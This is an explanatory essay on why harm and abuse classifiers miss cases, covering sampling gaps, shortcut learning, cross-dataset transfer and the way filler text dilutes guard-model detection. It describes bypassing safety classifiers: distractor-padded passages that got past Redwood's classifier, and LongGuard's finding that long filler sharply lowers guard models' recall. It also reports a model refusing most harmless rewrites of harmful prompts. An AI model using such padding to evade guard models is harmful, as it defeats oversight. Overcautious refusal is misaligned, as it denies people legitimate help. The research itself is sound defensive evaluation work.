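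Feldman's main result concerns subtypes that appear exactly once in a sample of n examples. Such a subtype might have a probability near 1/n, which makes it worth learning, or it might be so rare that it will hardly ever recur. The learner cannot tell which from a single example, so if it ignores all such examples, it loses the useful ones too. With 50,000 examples, 50,000 subtypes that follow Zipf's law and a yes-or-no label, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of future cases then come from unseen subtypes, and guessing on those gives an overall error of 8.5%. If the learner also does no better than guessing on subtypes it has seen once, the error rises by another four percentage points.

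Feldman describes later work with Chiyuan Zhang that provides some direct evidence for this. Removing memorised examples from image datasets made classifiers significantly less accurate. They also found pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the classifier much worse on the test image. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether theoretical settings of this kind generalise to more typical datasets.

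### From unseen subtypes to missed cases

The assumption that unseen labels are unpredictable is often too pessimistic for a category such as violence. A classifier that has learned from stabbings and shootings may recognise a spearing, and the guardrail study described earlier found little or no drop in performance on three of the four risk topics it removed from training. Rare examples may also help with cases unlike any single one of them, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine features memorised from separate examples.

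If M is the missing mass, overall recall is (1 − M) times recall on seen subtypes plus M times recall on unseen ones. Suppose a classifier trained on the 5,000 examples above has 99% recall on seen subtypes. Its overall recall is 93% if it misses every case from an unseen subtype, and 99% if it does as well on unseen subtypes as on seen ones. Unseen subtypes can therefore lower overall recall by at most M, and may lower it by far less.

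The formula can also underestimate what a sample misses, because one example may not be enough to learn a subtype. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose counting every subtype seen fewer than a minimum number of times. The last column of the table above uses a minimum of five. After 50,000 examples, hardly any future cases come from unseen subtypes, but 4.4% come from subtypes with four examples or fewer. Redwood's results on rewrites at a threshold of 0.5 showed that even thousands of examples may not be enough.

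All these figures depend on how the category is divided into subtypes. If each of the 1,000 rare subtypes were split into ten, the missing mass after 5,000 examples would rise from 6.1% to 9.5%. If they were merged into ten broad subtypes, it would be almost zero. The passages and the classifier would be the same in every case. Pal and colleagues saw this effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. They first divided the recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The share of the data in states with few examples rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in states seen fewer than five times.

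A useful division into subtypes would group cases that a classifier learns together, but the names of the subtypes don't show which cases those are. Li and colleagues allow a more practical test, which counts a failure as new if the fixes already made for earlier failures would not have prevented it. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) avoids subtypes by extending the Good–Turing estimate to examples with a measure of distance between them. A new case then counts as missing when no example lies within a chosen distance. This still requires choosing how to measure distance, and two passages that seem close by one measure may be far apart for the classifier.

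The calculation also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample. An estimate based on violent posts from Parler would reveal little about the incel forum. Li and colleagues extend their method to samples that differ from future cases, but only when the difference is known.

The missing mass is almost irrelevant when someone looks for gaps on purpose. After 50,000 examples, about seven of the 1,000 rare subtypes are still unseen, and a random case has only a 0.07% chance of belonging to one of them. But someone who finds one that the classifier fails to recognise can use it in every attempt. Redwood's classifier missed only two of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, yet a determined researcher got a plainly stated death past it in about an hour. Conversely, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure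 does not establish how often that failure occurs.

### The rule of three

The expression (1 − p)^n from the missing-mass formula also applies to testing a finished classifier. If the classifier's true failure rate is p, this is the chance that it makes no mistakes in n random trials. That chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, and lower for any higher failure rate. When a classifier makes no mistakes in n trials, statisticians therefore take 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate, which is known as the rule of three.

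The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not one of 0.5%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

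If a subtype named in advance is absent from the sample, the rule limits how common it can be. For example, if 5,000 random examples include no poisonings, poisoning probably makes up less than 0.06% of the category. Absent subtypes can still be important in total. In the example above, each of the 607 unseen subtypes is well below 0.06%, but together they make up 6.1% of future cases.

The rule also implies that confirming a very low failure rate takes a very large sample. Confirming a recall of 99.999%, Redwood's apparent target, at the 95% level would take 300,000 randomly chosen injuries without a single miss. Because injuries appear in 2.4% of snippets, that means drawing 12.5 million snippets, 125 times as many as in Redwood's test, and collecting 25 million labels if two people label each snippet. One miss would raise the requirement from 300,000 injuries to about 474,000. The two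 misses Redwood observed are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%, three times the observed rate.

Keyword rules would find injuries with much less effort, but the miss rate would apply only to the kinds of injury that the rules select. Ziegler and colleagues thought there was probably no unbiased alternative to random sampling. They hoped for methods that would be somewhat biased but more precise at very low failure rates.

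Checking each rare subtype separately is harder still. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses no more than 3% of the cases in one subtype, a tester needs about 100 examples of it, and the classifier must catch them all. If one in 10,000 violent passages belongs to the subtype, the tester would need a random sample of about a million violent passages to get that many examples. The tester would have to search for examples or write them instead, and the result would then depend on how well they represent the subtype.

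## Why can more examples of the same kind fail to help?

The missing-mass formula applies to gaps that arise by chance, which a large enough random sample will eventually fill. A larger sample can't fill gaps in the source itself. If every violent passage in the source mentions a weapon and no harmless passage does, the rules "there is a weapon" and "someone is hurt" fit a sample of any size equally well. A classifier that has learned the weapon rule will pass every test drawn from that source but fail to flag a drowning that involves no weapon.

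### How a classifier learns a shortcut

In logistic regression, training adjusts each feature's weight according to the errors on passages that contain that feature. Suppose one feature marks the mention of a weapon and another marks someone getting hurt. In the source just described, they occur in exactly the same passages, so their weights receive the same adjustments and end up equal. With equal numbers of violent and harmless passages, training might end with a weight of 3 for each feature and a constant of −3.

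| Passage | In the training data? | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, someone hurt | Yes | 3 | 0.95 |
| No weapon, nobody hurt | Yes | −3 | 0.05 |
| Weapon, nobody hurt | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| No weapon, someone hurt | No | 0 | 0.50 |

More passages of the kinds already in the training data may increase the weights, but the constant changes to match, so the last two scores stay at 0.50. Only passages of the missing kinds can separate the two features. A passage about a sword hanging over a fireplace, labelled harmless, lowers the weight for weapons, and one about a drowning, labelled violent, raises the weight for injuries. To separate features this way, some researchers write contrast pairs, which are nearly identical texts with opposite labels.

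The shortcut often has an even greater advantage in real text. Suppose 1,000 fight scenes all contain the word "sword" but describe injuries in 100 different wordings, each found in ten scenes. The program adjusts the weight of "sword" on all 1,000 scenes and the weight of each wording on only ten. Once "sword" alone produces high scores, the remaining errors are too small to raise the other weights much. Training on labelled examples can also strengthen shortcuts in current language models.

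More data can help if the source contains some exceptions. If 2% of passages break the weapon rule, a sample of 5,000 has about 100 exceptions and a sample of 50,000 has about 1,000, which might be enough to learn from. But the weapon rule alone is about 98% accurate on both samples, so a high test score would not show whether the classifier had learned a better rule.

*What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?* (Guo, Han and Huang, 2021) gives a small example of this. Its classifier, trained to sort Chinese news into politics, sport, education and computing, was right on 98.92% of test articles. But adding the word "team" to a sentence about education changed its answer to "sport". The classifier had also learned to associate a stock phrase from academic reports with sport, because many of the sport articles came from such reports.

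Gathering more natural text may not remove such associations. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) argues that they are unavoidable in hate speech data, because real posts reflect stereotypes and differences in power between groups.

Shortcuts also affect recent safety systems. Developers often train guard models on replies written by safety-trained language models. In this data, almost every reply that contains refusal wording is labelled harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models from six families and found that such wording made them more likely to classify a reply as harmless, wherever in the reply it appeared. More replies from the same source would presumably strengthen the association.

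*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a language model's refusals on 150 prompts from a collection of harmful requests and on a harmless rewrite of each that kept the sensitive words. The model, which had standard safety training, refused 148 of the harmful requests and 142 of the harmless ones. Its high refusal rate on harmful requests was therefore weak evidence that it could recognise harmful intent.

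### An experiment that separated size from topic

The main controlled experiment is dated because it used BERT, an early language model much smaller than today's. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained a classifier on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers had labelled 15,362 of them toxic, meaning rude, hateful or otherwise likely to make someone leave the conversation.

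The classifier was tested on tweets from two other datasets. Founta contributed 27,150 abusive, 4,965 hateful and 53,851 normal tweets, and Waseem contributed 3,430 sexist and 1,976 racist ones. The F1 scores for toxic and normal tweets averaged 0.90, but the classifier caught 94% of the abusive tweets, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. The average was still high because 72% of the toxic tweets were in the abusive group.

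To isolate the effect of size, the researchers compared training sets of 10,000 and 30,000 comments, each half toxic and half normal, with five random draws of each size. Average accuracy on each group of tweets stayed the same. Fixing the balance kept its effect from being mistaken for an effect of size. When they instead kept all the toxic comments and added more normal ones, the classifier caught fewer offensive tweets and correctly passed more normal ones. The comparison covers only a threefold increase from a fairly large starting point, so size may still matter outside that range.

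The researchers then used a program to group the comments into 20 topics according to which words tend to occur together, and sorted these topics into three categories by hand. General conversation made up 26% of the comments, and topics with swearing or frequently abused groups made up 20%. The remaining 54% concerned Wikipedia itself, such as editing, sources and copyright. In one of these Wikipedia topics, with words such as "page", "edit" and "article", only 0.4% of 10,471 comments were toxic, so a classifier could use editing vocabulary alone to label nearly all of them correctly as normal.

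Next, they trained classifiers on one category at a time, with the same number of toxic and normal comments from each. The classifier trained on Wikipedia topics caught more offensive tweets than the others, but it also flagged far more normal tweets. It had apparently learned that harmless text is about editing Wikipedia, so it labeled ordinary conversation as toxic. More toxic comments would not have fixed this, because the training set was missing other kinds of normal comments.

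Finally, they removed the Wikipedia topics from the full training set. The table shows the share of tweets each classifier got right. The sizes are approximate and were calculated from the published shares.

| | Full training set | Without normal comments on Wikipedia topics | Without any comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training comments | 160,000 | 76,000 | 73,000 |
| Abusive tweets | 94% | 96% | 95% |
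| Hateful tweets | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist tweets | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist tweets | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal tweets | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing the normal comments on Wikipedia topics improved the results in every row, even though it cut the training set by more than half. It also changed the balance of toxic and normal comments, but in the earlier trials, changing the balance had improved one kind of accuracy and worsened the other. F1 on Wikipedia's own test comments stayed at 0.89, so an in-distribution test would not have shown that the removed comments were doing harm.

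The gains are small, though. The classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets, since removing unhelpful comments doesn't add examples of sexism.

### Abuse without abusive words

Explicit abuse contains insults or swear words, while implicit abuse relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or insinuation. Abuse is rare, so people who build datasets often search for offensive words to find examples. The search affects which cases the dataset includes, as Redwood's keyword rules did.

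Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, studied implicit abuse in three Twitter datasets that label abuse, merely offensive language and normal speech separately. They counted abuse as implicit if it contained none of the 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words they searched for.

| Dataset | Tweets with a listed word | Abusive tweets without one |
|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 2,054 of 14,100 (15%) | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) |
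| Davidson | 24,563 of 24,783 (99%) | 22 of 1,430 (2%) |
| Founta | 31,945 of 99,996 (32%) | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) |

Collection of Davidson's tweets began with a search for slurs, whereas AbuseEval's tweets were found using less direct phrases such as "you are" and "gun control". At Davidson's rate, it would take about 2.4 million tweets to collect as many implicitly abusive tweets as AbuseEval has in 14,100. Part of the difference comes from the labels, because Davidson counts only hate speech as abuse and AbuseEval uses a broader definition.

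Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT classifiers on each dataset. Even when the test tweets came from the same dataset, the classifiers tended to call tweets without a listed word harmless. They also flagged harmless tweets that contained one, but the Davidson classifier did this much less often. Davidson has 3,992 normal tweets with such words, and its labellers were told not to judge by the words alone. Its negative examples therefore made the classifier rely less on the listed words, even though its positive examples contained hardly any implicit abuse.

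A larger dataset did not make up for differences between sources. On Davidson's test tweets, a classifier trained on Davidson had an average F1 of 0.752 over the three labels. A classifier trained on Founta, which is four times as large, scored 0.582, and one trained on both Founta and AbuseEval scored 0.577. On the other two datasets, training on two outside sources worked slightly better than training on either alone, so adding a source can help.

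Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, trained classifiers on abuse from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on anti-Asian tweets about the virus. The abuse was mostly explicit in one test set, where 85% of the abusive tweets contained direct insults, and mostly implicit in the other, where only 8% of a hand-checked sample did. They measured the probability that a classifier scores a random abusive tweet higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

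The classifier trained on 43,737 Wikipedia comments scored 0.74 on the mostly explicit tweets and 0.64 on the mostly implicit ones. A version trained only on explicit abuse, with 1,294 abusive examples, scored 0.71 and 0.58. The roughly 35,000 additional comments raised the score on the mostly implicit tweets by only 0.06. Training on the 2,319 mostly explicit pandemic tweets gave a score of 0.86 on the mostly implicit set, compared with 0.69 from training on 62,103 older tweets. Shared vocabulary and a shared target seem to have helped more than a large number of examples.

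The researchers also measured which concepts each classifier responded to. They collected 100 tweets that expressed a concept, such as implicit anti-Asian abuse. The classifier represents each tweet as a list of numbers, and averaging the lists for five randomly chosen tweets gives a direction v that stands for the concept. For another tweet x, they calculated

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the tweet's list of numbers and h converts that list into a score for abuse. If S(x) is positive, a small step in the direction of the concept raises the score. The sensitivity is the share of 2,000 random tweets for which this happens, averaged over 1,000 directions.

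The Wikipedia classifier's sensitivity to explicit anti-Asian abuse was 0.96. Its sensitivity to implicit abuse was 0.00 with examples from one dataset and 0.32 with examples from the other, and neither figure differed significantly from the result for random tweets. A classifier trained on the mostly implicit pandemic tweets responded to both kinds of anti-Asian abuse, but its sensitivity to general hate from before the pandemic was 0.00.

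Measuring a classifier's sensitivity doesn't replace measuring its accuracy. The classifier trained on 2,319 pandemic tweets had no significant sensitivity to implicit abuse, yet it ranked the tweets with mostly implicit abuse well.

When the researchers added all 16,000 training tweets from the mostly implicit dataset to the Wikipedia comments, the score on that dataset's test tweets rose from 0.64 to 0.72. When they added only the 3,000 that their method rated least explicit, it rose to 0.81. They chose 3,000 after comparing results on the same test tweets, so the advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

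Implicit abuse remains difficult for newer classifiers to detect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models for detecting hate speech in Bangla do well on standard tests but much worse on implicit hate that uses sarcasm or emojis. According to *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the internal representations of hate speech detection models separate explicit hate from harmless text well, but group implicit hate with harmless text. If a model represents two texts almost identically, a classifier built on that representation will have difficulty labeling them differently.

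### Violence in fan fiction and ancient texts

The same selection problems arise with violent stories, although these describe harm to someone else, whereas abuse is something a writer does to a target. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) built a violence detector from almost 7.9 million stories on Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site where authors tag their own work. Authors had marked 571,525 of them as containing graphic violence. These labels are rough, because the tags don't show where in a story the violence occurs and authors may choose not to give warnings.

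Since this was a first attempt, the researchers wanted the violent and harmless stories to be as easy to tell apart as possible. They kept a violent story for their smaller collection if at least half of its other tags appeared on other violent stories, and lowered the cutoff to 40% for a larger collection. They chose harmless stories whose other tags were the least associated with violence.

This gave the classifier cleaner examples but worse coverage. Even the larger collection contained only 16,030 violent stories, 2.8% of those marked as violent. The selection would probably keep a vampire story tagged "blood drinking" but drop a gentle romance with one brutal chapter, as well as harmless stories about monsters. It also made a story's subject a better predictor of its label than it is on the site as a whole, so the classifier was more likely to use subject as a shortcut. The test could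 not reveal this because the test stories were selected the same way.

The best classifier, which counted words and pairs of words, reached an F1 of 0.798 on the smaller collection with two violent stories for every three harmless ones. With nearly three times as many stories in the same proportions, its F1 fell to 0.780, while BERT's rose from 0.737 to 0.776. The looser cutoff also made the larger collection more varied and probably harder, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. Some of the same researchers later labelled individual passages instead of whole stories (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024, *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*). They collected 4,135 passages covering eight kinds of warning and found that the labels were subjective and that detection was difficult but feasible.

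More training examples of the same kind can help when the test examples are also of that kind. Abdelhalim and Regneri (2025), in *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts*, trained BERT on English translations of Plutarch, the ancient Greek biographer, with only 332 violent passages. They then had a language model write three paraphrases of every training passage, violent or not. Recall rose from 78% to 99% and F1 from 0.83 to 0.93, with almost no loss of precision.

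The test passages came from the same 13 books as the training passages. The paraphrases may have helped the classifier recognise Plutarch's battles and assassinations in different words, but the test could not show whether the classifier would recognise violence in a medieval chronicle or a modern newspaper. Abdelhalim and Regneri expect their results to hold for other periods but acknowledge that they have not shown this.

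### Other genres and languages

A classifier can rely on shortcuts that work in the genre it was trained on but fail in another. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) applied a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text to old books and newspapers. Words such as "fear" and "army" seemed to raise its scores even where they carried no threat. One passage with a high toxicity score mentions the army only in a remark that there would be more census takers than soldiers. A Bible passage about food laws and tithes scored 0.99, and a French text about the inscription on a church bell, mostly in capital letters, scored 0.97.

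The researchers suspect that archaic language raised the Bible passage's score. More web comments would probably not teach the classifier how people wrote about farming and worship centuries ago. The researchers chose these examples from texts with very high scores and did not measure how often such mistakes occur.

Language is easier to study systematically because researchers can train on one language and test on another. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 on hate speech data in each of 14 languages, then tested every copy on all 14. Where they had enough data, they used about 9,000 training examples, half of them hateful.

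Models trained and tested on the same language had average F1 scores between 75 and 96 out of 100. Scores varied much more when models were tested on a different language. The model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, as high as the model trained on Hindi, and the model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, close to the 80 scored by the model trained on Persian. But the model trained on Bengali scored 42 on German, and the model trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic, where random guessing would score about 50.

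Similarity between the two languages predicted these scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The correlation was 0.35 for overlap in the years of collection and −0.19 for the difference in dataset size. The last figure is weak evidence about how much size matters, because the researchers had deliberately made most of the training sets about equally large.

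Their experiments with combined data are more informative. When they merged the training sets of all 14 languages, the score on English rose from 96 to 98, but Persian fell from 80 to 64 and Hindi from 85 to 73. A smaller mixture, with 2,000 examples from each language, scored 67 on Persian and 81 on Hindi. Training only on groups of languages that had transferred well to one another raised Persian to 83 and Hindi to 90. The researchers had chosen these groups using the earlier test results, which explains part of the improvement.

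The team also read examples that the models got right and wrong. Models often recognised explicit insults and death wishes even in languages unrelated to the one they were trained on. A model trained on Persian recognised a French sentence that combined a death wish with a racial insult, and a model trained on Spanish recognised crude insults to feminists in Chinese. The Spanish-trained model missed a Chinese remark that disparaged women by alluding to an emperor whose consort's family ruined his reputation. A model trained on Korean did better on such allusions. These are selected examples, but they fit the earlier finding that implicit abuse transfers poorly.

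### Do the labels simply mean different things?

Performance can drop between datasets without a failure of learning, because teams define abuse differently, just as they do violence. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes poor transfer in earlier research to both shortcuts and differing definitions. *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes poor transfer as a common failure and notes that the benchmarks it uses follow different labelling schemes.

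AbuseEval shows how much labels alone can matter, because it relabels the tweets of an older dataset called OLID. Crowd workers had marked 4,640 of those tweets as offensive, and experts later judged only 2,927 of these to be abusive. A perfect detector of OLID's offensive category would therefore have a precision of just 63% if it were used to find abuse.

Differences in definition do not explain everything, however. Yin and Zubiaga's classifiers missed abuse without slurs or swear words even in test tweets from the dataset they were trained on, where the same labelling rules applied. Labellers may be less consistent on implicit cases, which could explain some of these misses, but a conflict between two datasets' definitions could not. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed normal comments about Wikipedia from the training data, the definitions used to label the training comments and the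 test tweets did not change, so the improvement had to come from the new mix of training comments.

The historical texts contain an example of each cause. The web-trained classifier gave a score of 0.99 to a newspaper report about a man who cut his mother's throat. Arnett and colleagues count this as a mistake because the report does not promote violence, but Redwood's labellers would have called it an injury. The food laws in the Bible passage are harder to explain by a difference in definitions.

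A model may also transfer poorly between datasets that share a definition. The English and French datasets in the 14-language study define hate speech in the same words, yet the English model scored 78 on French and the French model scored 94. The language difference may explain much of that gap, but labellers can also apply the same definition differently.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effects of dataset and language. They trained a classifier on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. They called the drop in performance from OLID to MLMA's English posts the dataset effect, and any further drop on French or Arabic the language effect. The dataset effect was much larger.

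This result doesn't show whether labels or content caused the drop, since the dataset effect includes both. MLMA's creators found posts by searching for words about identity, so its topics differ from OLID's. Its labels also differ. Ren and colleagues counted every post not marked purely "normal" as offensive, including those marked only "fearful". Only 11.8% of MLMA's English test posts were non-offensive, compared with about two thirds of OLID's posts. Ren and colleagues suggest that if a little new training data quickly restores performance, differences in labelling are probably the main cause. But a few new examples could also help by supplying missing topics or vocabulary.

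The same uncertainty applies to the sexist tweets, of which the Wikipedia classifier caught only 26%. Wikipedia's labellers looked for comments that would drive someone out of a conversation, but the Waseem labels also cover unjustified criticism of a minority and posts that defend sexism. Some of the missed tweets may not be toxic by Wikipedia's definition. Relabelling a sample by that definition would show how many the classifier should have caught.

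## Why does unrelated text make a violent sentence harder to detect?

Redwood's classifier caught nearly every injury in ordinary fan fiction, but it missed several plainly stated ones surrounded by unrelated text. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reprints some of these passages. Most begin with a few gentle, romantic sentences, then describe a sudden death or stabbing in a handful of words, and then switch to something unrelated, such as advertising copy. dmz's example ends with a list of patrol equipment, and the injury takes up seven of its 73 words.

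The romance and the advertising are distractor text, which has no bearing on the correct label but changes the classifier's score. Alexander suspects that they gave the classifier other genres to choose from, so "violent action scene" was no longer the obvious answer. This is a conjecture based on a few passages. To test it, one would keep the injury fixed and replace the romance with neutral text of the same length. One of the missed passages doesn't fit the pattern, because it never changes genre and just describes flames on a man's skin in soothing words.

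Some distractor text counts as evidence against the category. In the earlier logistic regression example, "knife" and "blood" gave a sentence a score of 0.73. Adding "bread", which has a weight of −2, would lower the score to 0.27, even though the sentence would still describe the same violence. Neutral words, which have a weight of zero, would not change the score because this program adds up its weights. If a program averaged the weights instead, neutral words would affect the score too. "Knife" and "blood" have an average weight of 2, but adding 98 neutral words would reduce the average to 0.04. This is an effect of dilution, which means that the evidence makes up a smaller share of the input as other text is added.

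The Redwood passages are short, and their writers used the rewriting software to lower the scores, so their distractor text probably worked more like "bread" than like neutral words. Measuring dilution requires filler that nobody chose for its effect on the classifier.

### Harmful samples in Wikipedia text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. They took harmful and harmless samples from 17 existing benchmarks and added text from English Wikipedia to each. The finished texts ranged from about 250 to 32,000 words, with the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. To keep the filler neutral, they first checked it with a set of guard models and discarded every piece that any of them flagged.

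Unsafe recall, the share of harmful texts that a model flags, fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest texts. Safe recall, the share of harmless texts that a model passes, fell by only one point. The table gives unsafe recall for six of the configurations.

| Guard model | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
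| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78% | 37% | 17% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lost the fewest points, 15. It is the largest of the models and reasons in writing before it answers, but neither fact obviously explains the result. Two other models that reason before answering lost 44 and 63 points, and the second-largest model, Llama Guard 4, lost 48.

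The steady average for safe recall does not mean that the models remained good at recognising harmless text. ShieldGemma classified every text of 16,000 words or more as safe, whether or not it was harmful. Safe recall rose with length in 11 of the 15 configurations, which is consistent with the models drifting towards answering "safe" regardless of content. It fell in the other four, which sometimes produced output that the researchers counted as wrong because they could not interpret it as a verdict. At 32,000 words, 40% of WildGuard's answers were uninterpretable, so part of its collapse is a failure to answer in the right format.

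Wikipedia is an unusual setting for a harmful request, so Chen, Wu and Hu repeated the test on six of the models with other kinds of filler. Average recall fell from 69% to 27% with real chatbot conversations, from 84% to 49% with code and from 72% to 39% with Chinese Wikipedia text.

They also compared random Wikipedia text with text on the same topic as the sample. Same-topic filler did two to four points less damage, depending on length. This fits Alexander's idea that a change of subject distracts the classifier, but the difference is small compared with the overall drop of 50 points. The comparison is also a weak test of the idea because both kinds of filler are encyclopedia articles, so the genre doesn't change.

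### Dilution and length

Adding filler makes a text longer and reduces the share of it that is harmful, so either change could explain the fall in recall. To separate the two, Chen, Wu and Hu made a second set of long texts by repeating the harmful sample until it filled the required length. These texts are as long as the others but contain no filler.

| Average unsafe recall | 250 words | 32,000 words | Change |
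|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sample in Wikipedia text | 76% | 25% | −51 points |
| Harmful sample repeated | 85% | 68% | −18 points |

These averages leave out the two loose settings. The rows already differ at 250 words because most samples are shorter than that and need some filler. If the effects of length and dilution are additive, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33.

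That split is approximate. Repeating a request hundreds of times gives the model hundreds of chances to detect it, which could hide some of the effect of length. The repeated text is also probably unlike anything in the training data, which could lower recall for reasons unrelated to length. Still, the contrast is large enough to show that these models do much better on a long text when all of it is harmful.

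Recall was also higher when the harmful sample came at the very start or end of the text than in between. For users' requests, the gap grew from 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000 words. A test that always puts the harmful sample first would miss much of the loss in recall.

### How attention spreads out

The guard models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer breaks a text into tokens and combines information from them through many components called attention heads. Each head gives every token a relevance score s, and the token's share of the head's attention is

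e^s / (the sum of e^s over all tokens)

Attention shares always add up to 1, so each additional token takes a little from the rest. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, and an attention head gives each of them 20 times the weight of a filler token. With n filler tokens, the passage receives 50 × 20 / (50 × 20 + n) of the attention.

| Filler tokens | Harmful share of the text | Harmful share of the attention |
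|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 17% |
| 30,000 | 0.2% | 3% |

The head distinguishes harmful tokens from filler equally well in every row, but in the last row 97% of the information it passes on comes from filler.

A head could compensate by giving the harmful tokens much more weight, but only up to a point. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can receive more than e^δ/n of its attention. This is because a token's weight before normalisation is at most e^δ times the smallest such weight, and the sum it is divided by is at least n times the smallest. The paper also proves that δ has a fixed limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and softmax attention, so every token's share approaches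 zero as the text grows.

The proof does not establish how long the text has to be. When two versions of Google's Gemma model processed a file of about 4,000 tokens, their average δ values were 5.7 and 5.8, so the top token could have about 300 times the weight of the bottom one. But the head with the widest spread in the smaller model had a δ of 14.8, which allows a ratio of about 2.6 million, so 30,000 filler tokens need not be a problem for a head like that.

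Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. The head focused on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the size of the set. Apparently, the gap between the right item's score and the other scores was wide enough for small sets but too narrow for large ones, and training did not require a wider gap.

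Chen, Wu and Hu measured attention directly in six of their guard models, at the point where each model gives its verdict. As the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of attention on the harmful sample fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value, a much smaller fall than the 26-fold one in the example above. The models' preference for the answer "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank. When the harmful sample filled the whole text, its share of attention rose with length, and the preference for "unsafe" did not consistently shrink.

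Attention and recall could fall together without one causing the other, so the researchers also tested the models with parts of the text hidden. In texts of 8,000 words or more, the six models caught 47.8% of harmful samples. Hiding all the filler raised this to 70.2%, not far below the 79% that the same models averaged at 250 words. Hiding everything except an equally short stretch of filler lowered it to 24.0%, and these detections were probably false alarms, since no harmful text was visible. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only when the harmful part remained.

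A small fraction of attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, gave the harmful sample far more attention per word than they gave the filler. Another intervention multiplied these heads' attention to the sample by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so the attention of these heads does influence the verdict. But hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points, so the filler must also lower recall in ways this intervention doesn't address.

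Boosting attention to the harmful sample alone requires knowing where it is. A more practical method is to multiply all the scores in selected heads by the same number, which makes those heads more selective throughout the text. In the example with 30,000 filler tokens, doubling the scores would turn a weight of 20 into 400 and raise the harmful share of attention from 3% to 40%. When Chen, Wu and Hu doubled the scores in the most selective tenth of heads, average F1 at 32,000 words rose from 40% to 56%, compared with 83% for the unmodified models at 250 words. This improvement required no further training, so the models already contained some of the information needed for detection.

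### Share, position and explicitness

An earlier study diluted the harmful text less but set a harder task. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general-purpose language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Most lists were between 600 and 6,000 tokens long, with harmful sentences making up 5% to 50% of the text. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters, and had no special training for the task.

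When Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models' recall and precision on the harmful sentences both fell. Both rose when the harmful share increased. The models did best overall, counting both kinds of sentence equally, when about a quarter of the text was harmful. When half was harmful, they found more of the harmful sentences but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones.

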